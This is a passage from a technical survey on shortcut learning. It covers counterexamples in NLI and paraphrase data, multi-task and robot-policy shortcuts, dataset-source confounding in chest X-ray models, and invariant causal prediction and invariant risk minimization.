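The other task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training set, QQP, pairs made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second is whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

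A BERT model without pre-training scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. The pre-trained version scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with ten times as much pre-training text, scored 77.1%. No model scored above 43% on PAWS, with or without pre-training.

Tu and colleagues found that the pre-trained models had learned from a small number of counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut in the training data, and that pre-training gave little protection without them. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but the second does not follow. The researchers ranked all the pairs not labelled "follows" by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this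 effect.

QQP has only 247 pairs like those in PAWS, and the rule for classifying them is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on the true feature, and it also depends on the shortcut. According to *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the proportion of counterexamples a model needs to do equally well with and without it.

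Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped rising after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise notes that fine-tuning for more than ten passes significantly improves performance on HANS. A developer who ends training when the held-out score levels off will miss these later gains.

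A model that relies almost completely on the shortcut can still score near 50% on HANS overall, because "follows" is the right answer for half the pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the pairs where the sentences shared their words but the second did not follow from the first.

A feature unrelated to the label can also lack counterexamples by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is equally likely to take either value. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positive examples is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 when n is 10. Among 1,000 such features, about two would take the same value in all ten positive examples. Ten more positive examples would almost certainly include counterexamples to both.

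### What the other datasets added

Tu and colleagues then fine-tuned one pre-trained model on several datasets at once, with a separate final classification layer for each dataset. For natural language inference, the auxiliary data were a second inference dataset (SNLI), QQP and the PAWS training pairs. For paraphrases, they were MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Model and test | Target dataset alone | With auxiliary datasets |
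|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa-base on HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT-base on PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa-base on PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by at most one percentage point. The gains were largest on PAWS, where counterexamples were rarest. RoBERTa did not improve on HANS, perhaps because it had already learned well from the counterexamples in MNLI.

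Dilution cannot easily explain these gains. Each dataset had its own classification layer, so the auxiliary data did not weaken the correlation in the target dataset. Further experiments also count against the explanation that the auxiliary datasets supplied counterexamples. Leaving out QQP, an ordinary paraphrase dataset, lowered BERT's HANS accuracy by 5.0 points, more than the 3.6 points lost by leaving out the PAWS pairs, which contradict the word-overlap rule by design.

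Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, the target dataset, lowered BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing all 727 counterexamples from MNLI, an auxiliary dataset, also lowered it to 44.3%, about the same as removing 727 random pairs. The auxiliary tasks helped the model learn more from the few counterexamples in the target dataset, but could not replace them.

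The HANS results fit this account. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI belong to just one of the three categories of sentence pair in HANS. With auxiliary data, BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on that category, but by only 2.8 and 0.4 points on the other two.

### Choosing data that breaks the correlation

Later experiments changed the training mix and measured reliance on the shortcut directly. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π₀, a pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and object to pick up. When they paired the instruction from one set with the camera position from the other, the robot often performed the task that went with the camera position. It succeeded at the instructed task 20%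 of the time, and human raters scored its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 out of 1.

Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. The new demonstrations didn't show either original object from the other camera position, but they paired each position with a second task, so a model could no longer fit the data using camera position alone. Generating artificial views of each scene from the other position helped less, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%.

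Variety in an irrelevant feature helps only if the feature varies independently of the task, and otherwise it can make matters worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on new combinations dropped to zero.

Adding a second source of data doesn't weaken a shortcut if the shortcut's cue never appears in that source. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which running code is useful, rewarding correct answers. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index entry on every factual question and on none of the maths problems. After training, the model searched the web on 0.9% of maths problems from another dataset, but on 40.1% when the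 tag was added. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it), so checking only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

In the reverse arrangement, the researchers put tags that suggested programming on the maths problems, and the model barely increased its use of code on tagged factual questions. During training it had improved at factual questions but not at maths, and the researchers suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

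Developers cannot collect counterexamples to shortcuts they do not know about, but counterexamples to known shortcuts might also protect against unknown ones. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 124 shortcuts that mislead models answering questions about pictures, such as inferring rain from an umbrella on a sunny day. After they fine-tuned a model on artificial images for most of the shortcuts, its accuracy on real pictures for the other shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%.

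This is better than the results with BERT would lead us to expect, since the model had been given no counterexamples to the shortcuts in the test. However, the test covered only about 25 shortcuts, and overall performance fell by about 14%. The researchers think it fell because the model had depended on shortcuts for some of its correct answers. The model may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would improve its performance on these questions but lower it on ordinary ones.

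### Auxiliary tasks that favour the true feature

An auxiliary task can favour the true feature if the task depends more on that feature than on the shortcut. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) proposes reconstruction as the auxiliary task, in which the model restores the original input from a noisy or incomplete version. Many language models already learn similarly during pre-training, by filling in missing words.

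In their simplest example, the true feature and the shortcut each have an average value of +1 or −1, depending on the label or on the spurious attribute. The true feature varies more around its average, with a variance σ² of 0.6 against 0.1 for the shortcut. A classifier prefers the shortcut because it is less noisy. For reconstruction, the best weight on a feature is

(σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + s²)

where s² is the variance of the added noise. With s² = 1 this gives 0.62 for the true feature and 0.52 for the shortcut, so reconstruction favours the feature that the classifier would neglect.

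This preference affects the classifier only if the shared layer has too little capacity to represent both features fully. With a tight limit on the size of the layer's weights, adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 94.0%. With a loose limit, adding reconstruction lowered it from 48.3% to 0%, because the model could reconstruct both features and still use the shortcut to classify.

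On real data the gains were small. For the bird photographs, Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained image model and added an auxiliary task, restoring hidden parts of each picture. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 80.1% with the task alone and rose to 83.3% when they also penalized large activations in the shared layer, but the penalty alone gave 82.0%, and repeated runs differed by several points. On a small set of online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, the auxiliary task alone raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%. Adding the penalty reduced it to 53.7%, although the penalty limits the model's capacity, as the theory requires. Without pre-training, the combined method did not help on the bird photographs, and worst-group accuracy was below 5% with or without it.

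### Spurious links between tasks

Training on several tasks can also strengthen a shortcut. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to recognize both cows and scenes. Its shared layers have to represent pastures for the scene task. If most cows in the training data stand in pastures, the part of the model that recognizes cows can also use this representation.

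Suppose the true feature for cows agrees with the cow label 80% of the time, the background feature agrees with the scene label 90% of the time, and the two labels match in 90% of the pictures. The background then agrees with the cow label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pictures. Its weight is log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, compared with 1.39 for the true feature, so the cow classifier follows the background when the two features disagree. In new data where the two labels match only half the time, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever the labels of two such tasks are correlated, the best classifier for each task gives some weight to the other task's feature.

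A model trained only to recognize cows could exploit the same correlation, but multi-task training further encourages the shared layers to represent the background. To measure the difference, Hu and colleagues calculated how much of a model's sensitivity to its input came from features irrelevant to the task. On artificial data, this share was 12.8% for single-task models and 24.6% for multi-task models. Their accuracy on data with a different correlation between the labels was 90.6% and 88.2%, respectively. On images of two digits side by side, with one task for reading each digit, multi-task training raised the share from 26.1% to 32.8% and lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 84.6%. The multi-task models had slightly higher training accuracy in both experiments, so they had not failed to fit the training data.

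*ORCA* (2025) describes a similar problem in a recommendation system that predicts both whether people will click on an item and how long they will spend on it. The model used its click signal as a shortcut for predicting time spent and became worse at predicting visits of moderate length. For instance, it linked a high chance of a click to a short visit.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, use labels to look for spurious correlations between tasks. They resample the data to change how common each class of one task is, and measure how much the correlation between its labels and another task's labels changes. The correlation stays the same if the two tasks' labels are independent or identical, and they treat the other task as spurious if the change is large. They then fine-tune each task's classifier so that it does not use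 information about its spurious tasks, and report better generalization than earlier methods on six benchmarks. But the correlation would also change if the link between two tasks were stable but imperfect, so the test may flag some links that a model could safely use.

Developers can also add a second task to isolate a known shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes models with two outputs, one for the label of interest and one for a confounding label correlated with it. Each output uses its own part of the model's internal representation, and training penalizes statistical dependence between the two parts. The second task draws the shortcut into the part that the main classifier does not use. The method requires a label for the confounder.

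## How combining datasets creates new shortcuts

Combining datasets can weaken a shortcut found in one of them, but it can also create a new one. If a label is more frequent in one dataset than in another, a model that recognizes which dataset an example came from can use that to predict the label. Dataset identity then works like any other spurious feature. It correlates with the label only in the combined data, because it is the same for every example within a single dataset.

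Chest X-rays show how strong this correlation can be. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, list how often various diseases occur in four public collections. Edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.01% of the X-rays in the CheXpert collection and in 2.11% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The odds of edema are therefore:

CheXpert: 0.2601/0.7399 = 0.352
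NIH: 0.0211/0.9789 = 0.0216

Based on the source alone, the odds of edema are about sixteen times as high for a CheXpert patient as for an NIH patient. Suppose a shadow on the lungs is eight times as common in patients with edema as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds by eight, so the probability of edema is 74% for a CheXpert patient with the shadow and 15% for an NIH patient with it. A model that could recognize the source would diagnose edema in the first patient and not in the second, although their lungs look the same.

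Ordinary training rewards a model for treating an image's resemblance to NIH's as evidence against edema. This makes the model more likely to miss edema in NIH patients who have it, and in patients at any new hospital where the images resemble NIH's but edema is common.

The shortcut also inflates test scores. Medical models are often scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. CheXpert has about 192,000 images and NIH about 113,000, so 95% of the edema cases in the pool come from CheXpert. A rule that ranked every CheXpert image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, would have an AUC of 0.70.

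### How easily models recognize a source

A model can use this shortcut only if the input reveals which dataset it came from. In 2011 Torralba and Efros tested this with "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. The classifier did significantly better than chance, even though it used only simple, hand-designed descriptions of each image.

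Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with web collections chosen for their size and variety. Their network identified which of three collections a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from one collection. The networks could tell these apart only by memorizing individual images, so the earlier result reflects real differences between the collections.

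These differences may have little to do with what the pictures show. In Liu and He's user study, people averaged only 45.4% on the three-way test. Resizing pictures to a common size leaves faint traces, and Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that the networks were using these traces to detect each image's original size. They gave trained networks meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, one of the collections. The networks assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp.

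Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. These networks identified the source 88–89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the images themselves. The differences can still contain some content, such as fine edges from the picture. When the researchers grouped the images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets for 46.95% of images. A simple classifier trained on the same content features scored 66.91%, which suggests that content also provides some clues. A model learning a label that correlates with the source can use either kind of clue.

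Removing the obvious clues from chest X-rays hardly reduces a network's ability to tell which dataset they came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) used the same four collections as Compton and colleagues, cropped the images to the lungs, and covered the top corners, where technicians' markers usually appear. A standard network still identified the source about 99% of the time. It did almost as well with only the heart and lungs visible, and reached 89% from the outlines of organs alone. Guessing would give 25%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports a near-perfect source classifier for these four collections.

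Compton and colleagues cut the images down much further. A network given only the 8 × 8 pixel square at the centre of an X-ray identified which of four collections the image came from 73.0% of the time. It was 99.6% accurate at the easier task of telling X-rays in MIMIC or CheXpert from those in NIH or PadChest.

Networks also encode the source of their data without being trained to. Compton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations just before the output of networks trained to detect diseases. The classifier could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals that were not in the network's training data. The same activations predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy. Information about the source is therefore available to the final layer, which may not use it.

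### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed the effect on a diagnosis in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Their model, mentioned earlier, recognized hospitals by a metal token. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

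A network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained only on data from the hospital being tested. The high combined score therefore came largely from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the pooled network's AUC fell to 0.815. The single-hospital networks scored lower, at 0.756 and 0.725, but these estimates are all imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Pooling may have helped there, but a developer who looked only at the combined score would have expected a much higher AUC.

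To isolate the effect of unequal disease rates, Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
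| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network did on its own hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

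To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Models trained on a dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain also did well on their own data and poorly elsewhere.

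Some of the performance the models kept on outside data may also have come from features other than signs of disease. The models could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either feature could be correlated with infection in both.

How people assemble a dataset seems to affect which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one specific shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. The sharpness and contrast classifiers could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

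### Adding a second hospital

Zech and colleagues studied one disease and one pair of training hospitals. Compton and colleagues tested how often the problem arises, using four collections and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"). For each label, they trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and a second network on X-rays from that hospital and another. They tested both networks on new X-rays from both hospitals, so the added training data came from a hospital that was also in the test.

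They divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and label, and compared the networks by worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. Some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more examples. When they limited the pooled data to the size of the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

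To check whether the networks were using the source, they sorted the test patients by whether the source alone would give the right answer. For edema, the "shortcut group" was CheXpert patients with edema and NIH patients without it, and the "leftover group" was CheXpert patients without edema and NIH patients with it. A network that got better at reading lungs should not become less accurate on either group, but one that relied on the source would improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group. The second pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell.

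This is good evidence that the networks used the source, but the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Adding a hospital with few cases also makes the disease rarer in the pooled data, which may make a network less likely to predict it for patients at any hospital. Zech and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by keeping the overall disease rate at 5%.

### Balancing the label rates

One remedy is to equalize the label rates before pooling. Compton and colleagues did this by removing patients without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. But this can remove most of a dataset. To raise NIH's edema rate to CheXpert's 26%, a developer would have to discard about 104,000 of NIH's 113,000 images.

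In the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, balanced pooling gave better worst-group accuracy than unbalanced pooling 45 times. It beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45 cases. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data. Across all comparisons, balanced pooling did worse than training on a single hospital 27% of the time, or 16% when both training sets were the same size. Some of the improvement may come from removing healthy patients, which also makes the disease more common in the pool.

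Balancing can fail even with plentiful data. It makes the label independent of the hospital across the whole dataset, but the two can still be dependent among images that look alike. Suppose an X-ray's brightness score goes up by one point if the patient is sick and by another if the image comes from hospital B rather than hospital A. Half the patients at each hospital are sick, so the data are balanced. A score of 0 means healthy and a score of 2 means sick. A score of 1 means either a sick patient at A or a healthy patient at B, so the model needs the hospital to tell them apart.

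Suppose the only other clue to the hospital is a marker that appears on 80% of B's images and 20% of A's. The best classifier labels an image with a score of 1 as healthy if it has the marker and sick if it doesn't. It misses 20% of the sick patients at A. At a new hospital with A's brightness and B's rate of marker use, it would miss 80% of sick patients. If the classifier could identify the hospital perfectly from the images, it could correct for brightness without error at A and B, so its errors there come from the marker being an imperfect clue.

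Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind, and one of their observations fits it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the networks for that disease encoded the hospital less clearly than the networks for other diseases (93% accuracy versus 99%).

Developers can also balance a dataset only across the sources they have recorded. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% among the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% among the emergency department ones. Balancing Mount Sinai against NIH would not remove this correlation between department and pneumonia.

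### Robot datasets that barely overlap

Robot training data often consists of many small datasets, each from one laboratory with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million demonstrations. But only 165 of its 182,158 distinct tasks appear in more than one of the sub-datasets that Xing and colleagues analysed. They told three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

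Xing and colleagues measure this kind of correlation with mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. They consider a factor u that matters for the task, such as the object to pick up, and a factor v that doesn't, such as the camera position. They assume two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of u or v, with u and v independent within each. The camera position then identifies which sub-dataset a demonstration came from but gives no further information about the object, so the mutual information between u and v is exactly one bit.

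They divide this bit by the average entropy of the two factors, which measures in bits how varied each factor is. In the pool, each factor's entropy is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus one bit for the choice of sub-dataset. The normalized mutual information is therefore

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of both factors in both sub-datasets. With one camera position and one object in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera position determines the object completely. With eight equally common camera positions and eight equally common objects in each, every entropy is 3 bits, C is 12 and the result is 0.25. The camera position still reveals one bit about the object, but that is now a small part of what the model has to know.

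Overlap between sub-datasets can reduce the information shared by factors such as camera position and object. Suppose two sub-datasets have different camera positions, and half of the demonstrations in each use its own object while the other half use an object common to both. The normalized mutual information between camera position and object is then 0.4, whereas it would be 1 if each sub-dataset used only its own object. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound that falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their values.

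The bound doesn't hold in general, because its proof in effect assumes that shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two cameras and two objects, but the first uses camera 1 in 90% of its demonstrations and object 1 in 90%, while the second uses each in 10%. The bound is zero, yet camera 1 and object 1 occur together in 41% of the pooled demonstrations instead of the 25% expected by chance. Data pooled from several hospitals has the same problem, since every hospital sees both sick and healthy patients but in different proportions.

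Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated environment in which a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and between one and five starting positions for the bowl, and recorded 200 demonstrations per position. They trained MiniVLA and π₀, which followed written instructions, and Diffusion Policy, which used only images. They then tested the robot with starting positions from one sub-dataset and camera angles from the other.

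When each sub-dataset had a narrow range of camera angles, or the two ranges were far apart, the models relied entirely on the shortcut and had a success rate of zero. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together removed the shortcut and raised the success rate above zero in all three models. The models stopped performing the wrong task before they learned to perform the right one. More starting positions also helped the two models that took instructions, but did not reduce the shortcut in Diffusion Policy. The variation has to be independent of the task, as the earlier experiment with ten camera positions showed.

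The distance between the ranges may matter because it increases the scale of camera angle as a feature. In a linear model, Xing and colleagues show that moving two sub-datasets further apart along one factor increases the initial gradient for that factor, much as the shortcut's larger scale made the model learn it faster at first in the earlier worked example. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ widely between sub-datasets while instructions are similar, which could explain why models follow the scene and ignore the instruction.

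The remedies Xing and colleagues tried on a real robot all make the sub-datasets overlap. In the experiment described earlier, adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, worked best. When collecting more data is impractical, developers can edit the images they have. In another experiment, the training images showed a banana only from the left camera and on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right camera and without the cloth. The researchers cut the objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted each object into the other's scenes. This lowered the robot's score for reliance on the shortcut from 0.8 to 0.25. A similar edit in simulation lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.68. The real-robot test used 20 demonstrations per object and 10 trials per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

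### When another source helps

Whether a new source helps more than it harms depends partly on how common each label is in it. Compton and colleagues found that, for most diseases, results were worse when the disease was rarer in the added hospital than in the original one. By contrast, adding a hospital with many cases can help when the original data has too few to learn from.

Task difficulty may also matter. Adding data from more hospitals nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often reduced it for pneumonia, even though the rates of both vary widely between hospitals. Cardiomegaly is easier to see in an X-ray, and its median worst-group accuracy was 36%, compared with 16% for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on an image's source when the disease is easy to detect, but they did not test this explanation.

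*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) considers a hospital that has used all its own data and is deciding whether to add data from other hospitals. More examples usually improve a model, but examples from elsewhere can make the training data less like the hospital's own patients. The paper proves that adding a source increases the distance between training and test data if that source is sufficiently further from the test data than the existing training data is. A greater distance raises the known upper bounds on the model's error, though the error itself need not rise.

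One study tested the effect of combining datasets by predicting which patients would die, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. Adding one hospital's data changed the AUC at another, with effects ranging from a small loss to a substantial gain. For example, data from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

To choose among sources in advance, Shen and colleagues turned the name-the-dataset test into a measure of distance. They trained a classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from the original hospital's, then averaged the probability it gave that the candidate's patients came from the candidate hospital. A value near 0.5 means the hospitals are hard to tell apart, and a value near 1 means they are very different. Hospitals with higher values tended to be worse sources of training data, though the correlation was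 weak (−0.30). Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the results.

Training on one hospital's own data gave an AUC of 0.842 at that hospital. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effect on subgroups was less predictable. Adding data from the most similar hospitals reduced worst-group accuracy at the same hospital from 75.0% to 50.0%, which Shen and colleagues attribute to small samples, but raised it at another hospital from 58.3% to 83.3%.

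Making the training data more similar to the test data is not enough to protect every group. In Compton and colleagues' comparisons, the test data included data from the added hospital, so adding that hospital always brought the training data closer to the test data. The worst-off group still lost accuracy in 43% of cases.

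## Training for predictions that hold across datasets

Balancing label rates and choosing similar hospitals both change the training data, which the developer then pools. Other methods use a record of which dataset each example came from to look for predictions that work the same way in every dataset. Most of these methods build on the idea from causal inference that the relation between a label and its causes is the same in every dataset if the datasets differ in everything except how the label arises from those causes.

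Suppose the label is the yield of a wheat field, its causes are rainfall and fertilizer, and another feature is the number of trucks that carry the harvest away. Regions differ in rainfall, fertilizer use and truck size. A field with a given amount of rain and fertilizer has the same expected yield everywhere, but ten truckloads mean a bigger harvest where the trucks are bigger. If a model leaves out a cause such as fertilizer, the relation between rainfall and yield can also shift, because yields at the same rainfall are higher in regions where farmers use more fertilizer.

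### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that the label is a linear function of its causes plus random noise, and that the noise has the same distribution in every environment. The environments may change any variable except the label itself, and the researcher doesn't need to know which variables changed. The procedure has four steps:

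1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether a single linear regression fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same variance of errors. One version fits the regression to all environments but one and checks its errors on the one left out. A faster version fits it to the pooled data and compares the errors between environments.
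3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Return the features that appear in every remaining subset.

For example, let X₁ be a cause with variance v, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. X₂ is then an anti-causal feature. With plenty of data from two environments, v = 1 and v = 4, the regressions are:

| Features used | Coefficients at v = 1 and v = 4 | Error variance at v = 1 and v = 4 | Result |
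|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 and 5 | discard |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | keep |
| X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | discard |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | keep |

Two subsets pass, and only X₁ is in both, so the procedure returns X₁. The regression on both features passes because X₂ changes between the environments only through Y. It would fail if the noise in X₂ also differed between them.

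If the test discards a valid subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the procedure returns is a cause. This is because the full set of causes is one of the subsets, and if it passes, no other feature can appear in every remaining subset. But the procedure can miss causes. With only one environment, it normally returns nothing because the empty subset is valid. Adding environments can only increase the number of identifiable causes.

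Peters and colleagues applied the method to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in cells where researchers had disabled other genes than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first one's activity.

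The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so 20 features give more than a million. The method also needs features that could cause the label, and a single pixel does not. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes an image as the product of hidden factors. Core factors, such as the shape of an animal, determine the label, while non-core factors, such as the background, affect only the image. Environments differ in how the factors occur together, but not in how the factors produce the image and the label.

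Zhang and colleagues prove that a model predicts as well as possible in a new environment if its predictions don't depend on the non-core factors, its training loss is the lowest possible, and every core factor in the new environment also occurred in training. Since the factors are hidden, the model has to learn features that isolate the core ones.

### A regression that changes between environments

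Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar linear example to show why this is difficult. The only difference from the example above is that the noise in Y now changes too:

X₁ = noise of variance v
Y = X₁ + noise of variance v
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The best coefficients for predicting Y are:

| Features used | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

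In general, the regression on both features gives coefficients of 1/(v + 1) for X₁ and v/(v + 1) for X₂. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance v and X₂ by noise of variance 1, so X₂ becomes the better predictor as v grows. The coefficient is the same in both environments only when the regression uses the causal feature alone.

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each environment gives a pooled rule with coefficients of 0.29 on X₁ and 0.71 on X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.59 at v = 1 and 0.84 at v = 4. The causal rule, which predicts that Y equals X₁, does worse in both training environments, with errors of 1 and 4. But in a new environment with v = 1 where the noise in X₂ has variance 100, the causal rule's error is still 1, while the pooled rule's is 51.

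Invariant causal prediction cannot find the causal rule here. The errors of the regression on X₁ have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so the test discards X₁ along with every other subset. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a weaker condition that would allow the noise to vary.

### Invariant risk minimization

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features that have the same best classifier in every environment:

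minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over w̄, for every e

Here w∘Φ is the whole model, Rᵉ is its expected loss in environment e, and w̄ is any classifier that could replace w. Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint requires that replacing the classifier while keeping the features could not lower the loss in any environment. In the linear example, X₁ meets the constraint with w = 1, but the pair of features does not, because the best classifier for the pair is (0.5, 0.5) in one environment and (0.2, 0.8) in the other.

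Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the constraint for classification as a conditional independence, provided that w can be any function:

Y ⊥ E | Φ(X)

Once the features are known, the environment E gives no further information about the label Y. If a model meets this condition, identifying which dataset an example came from would not improve the model's predictions.

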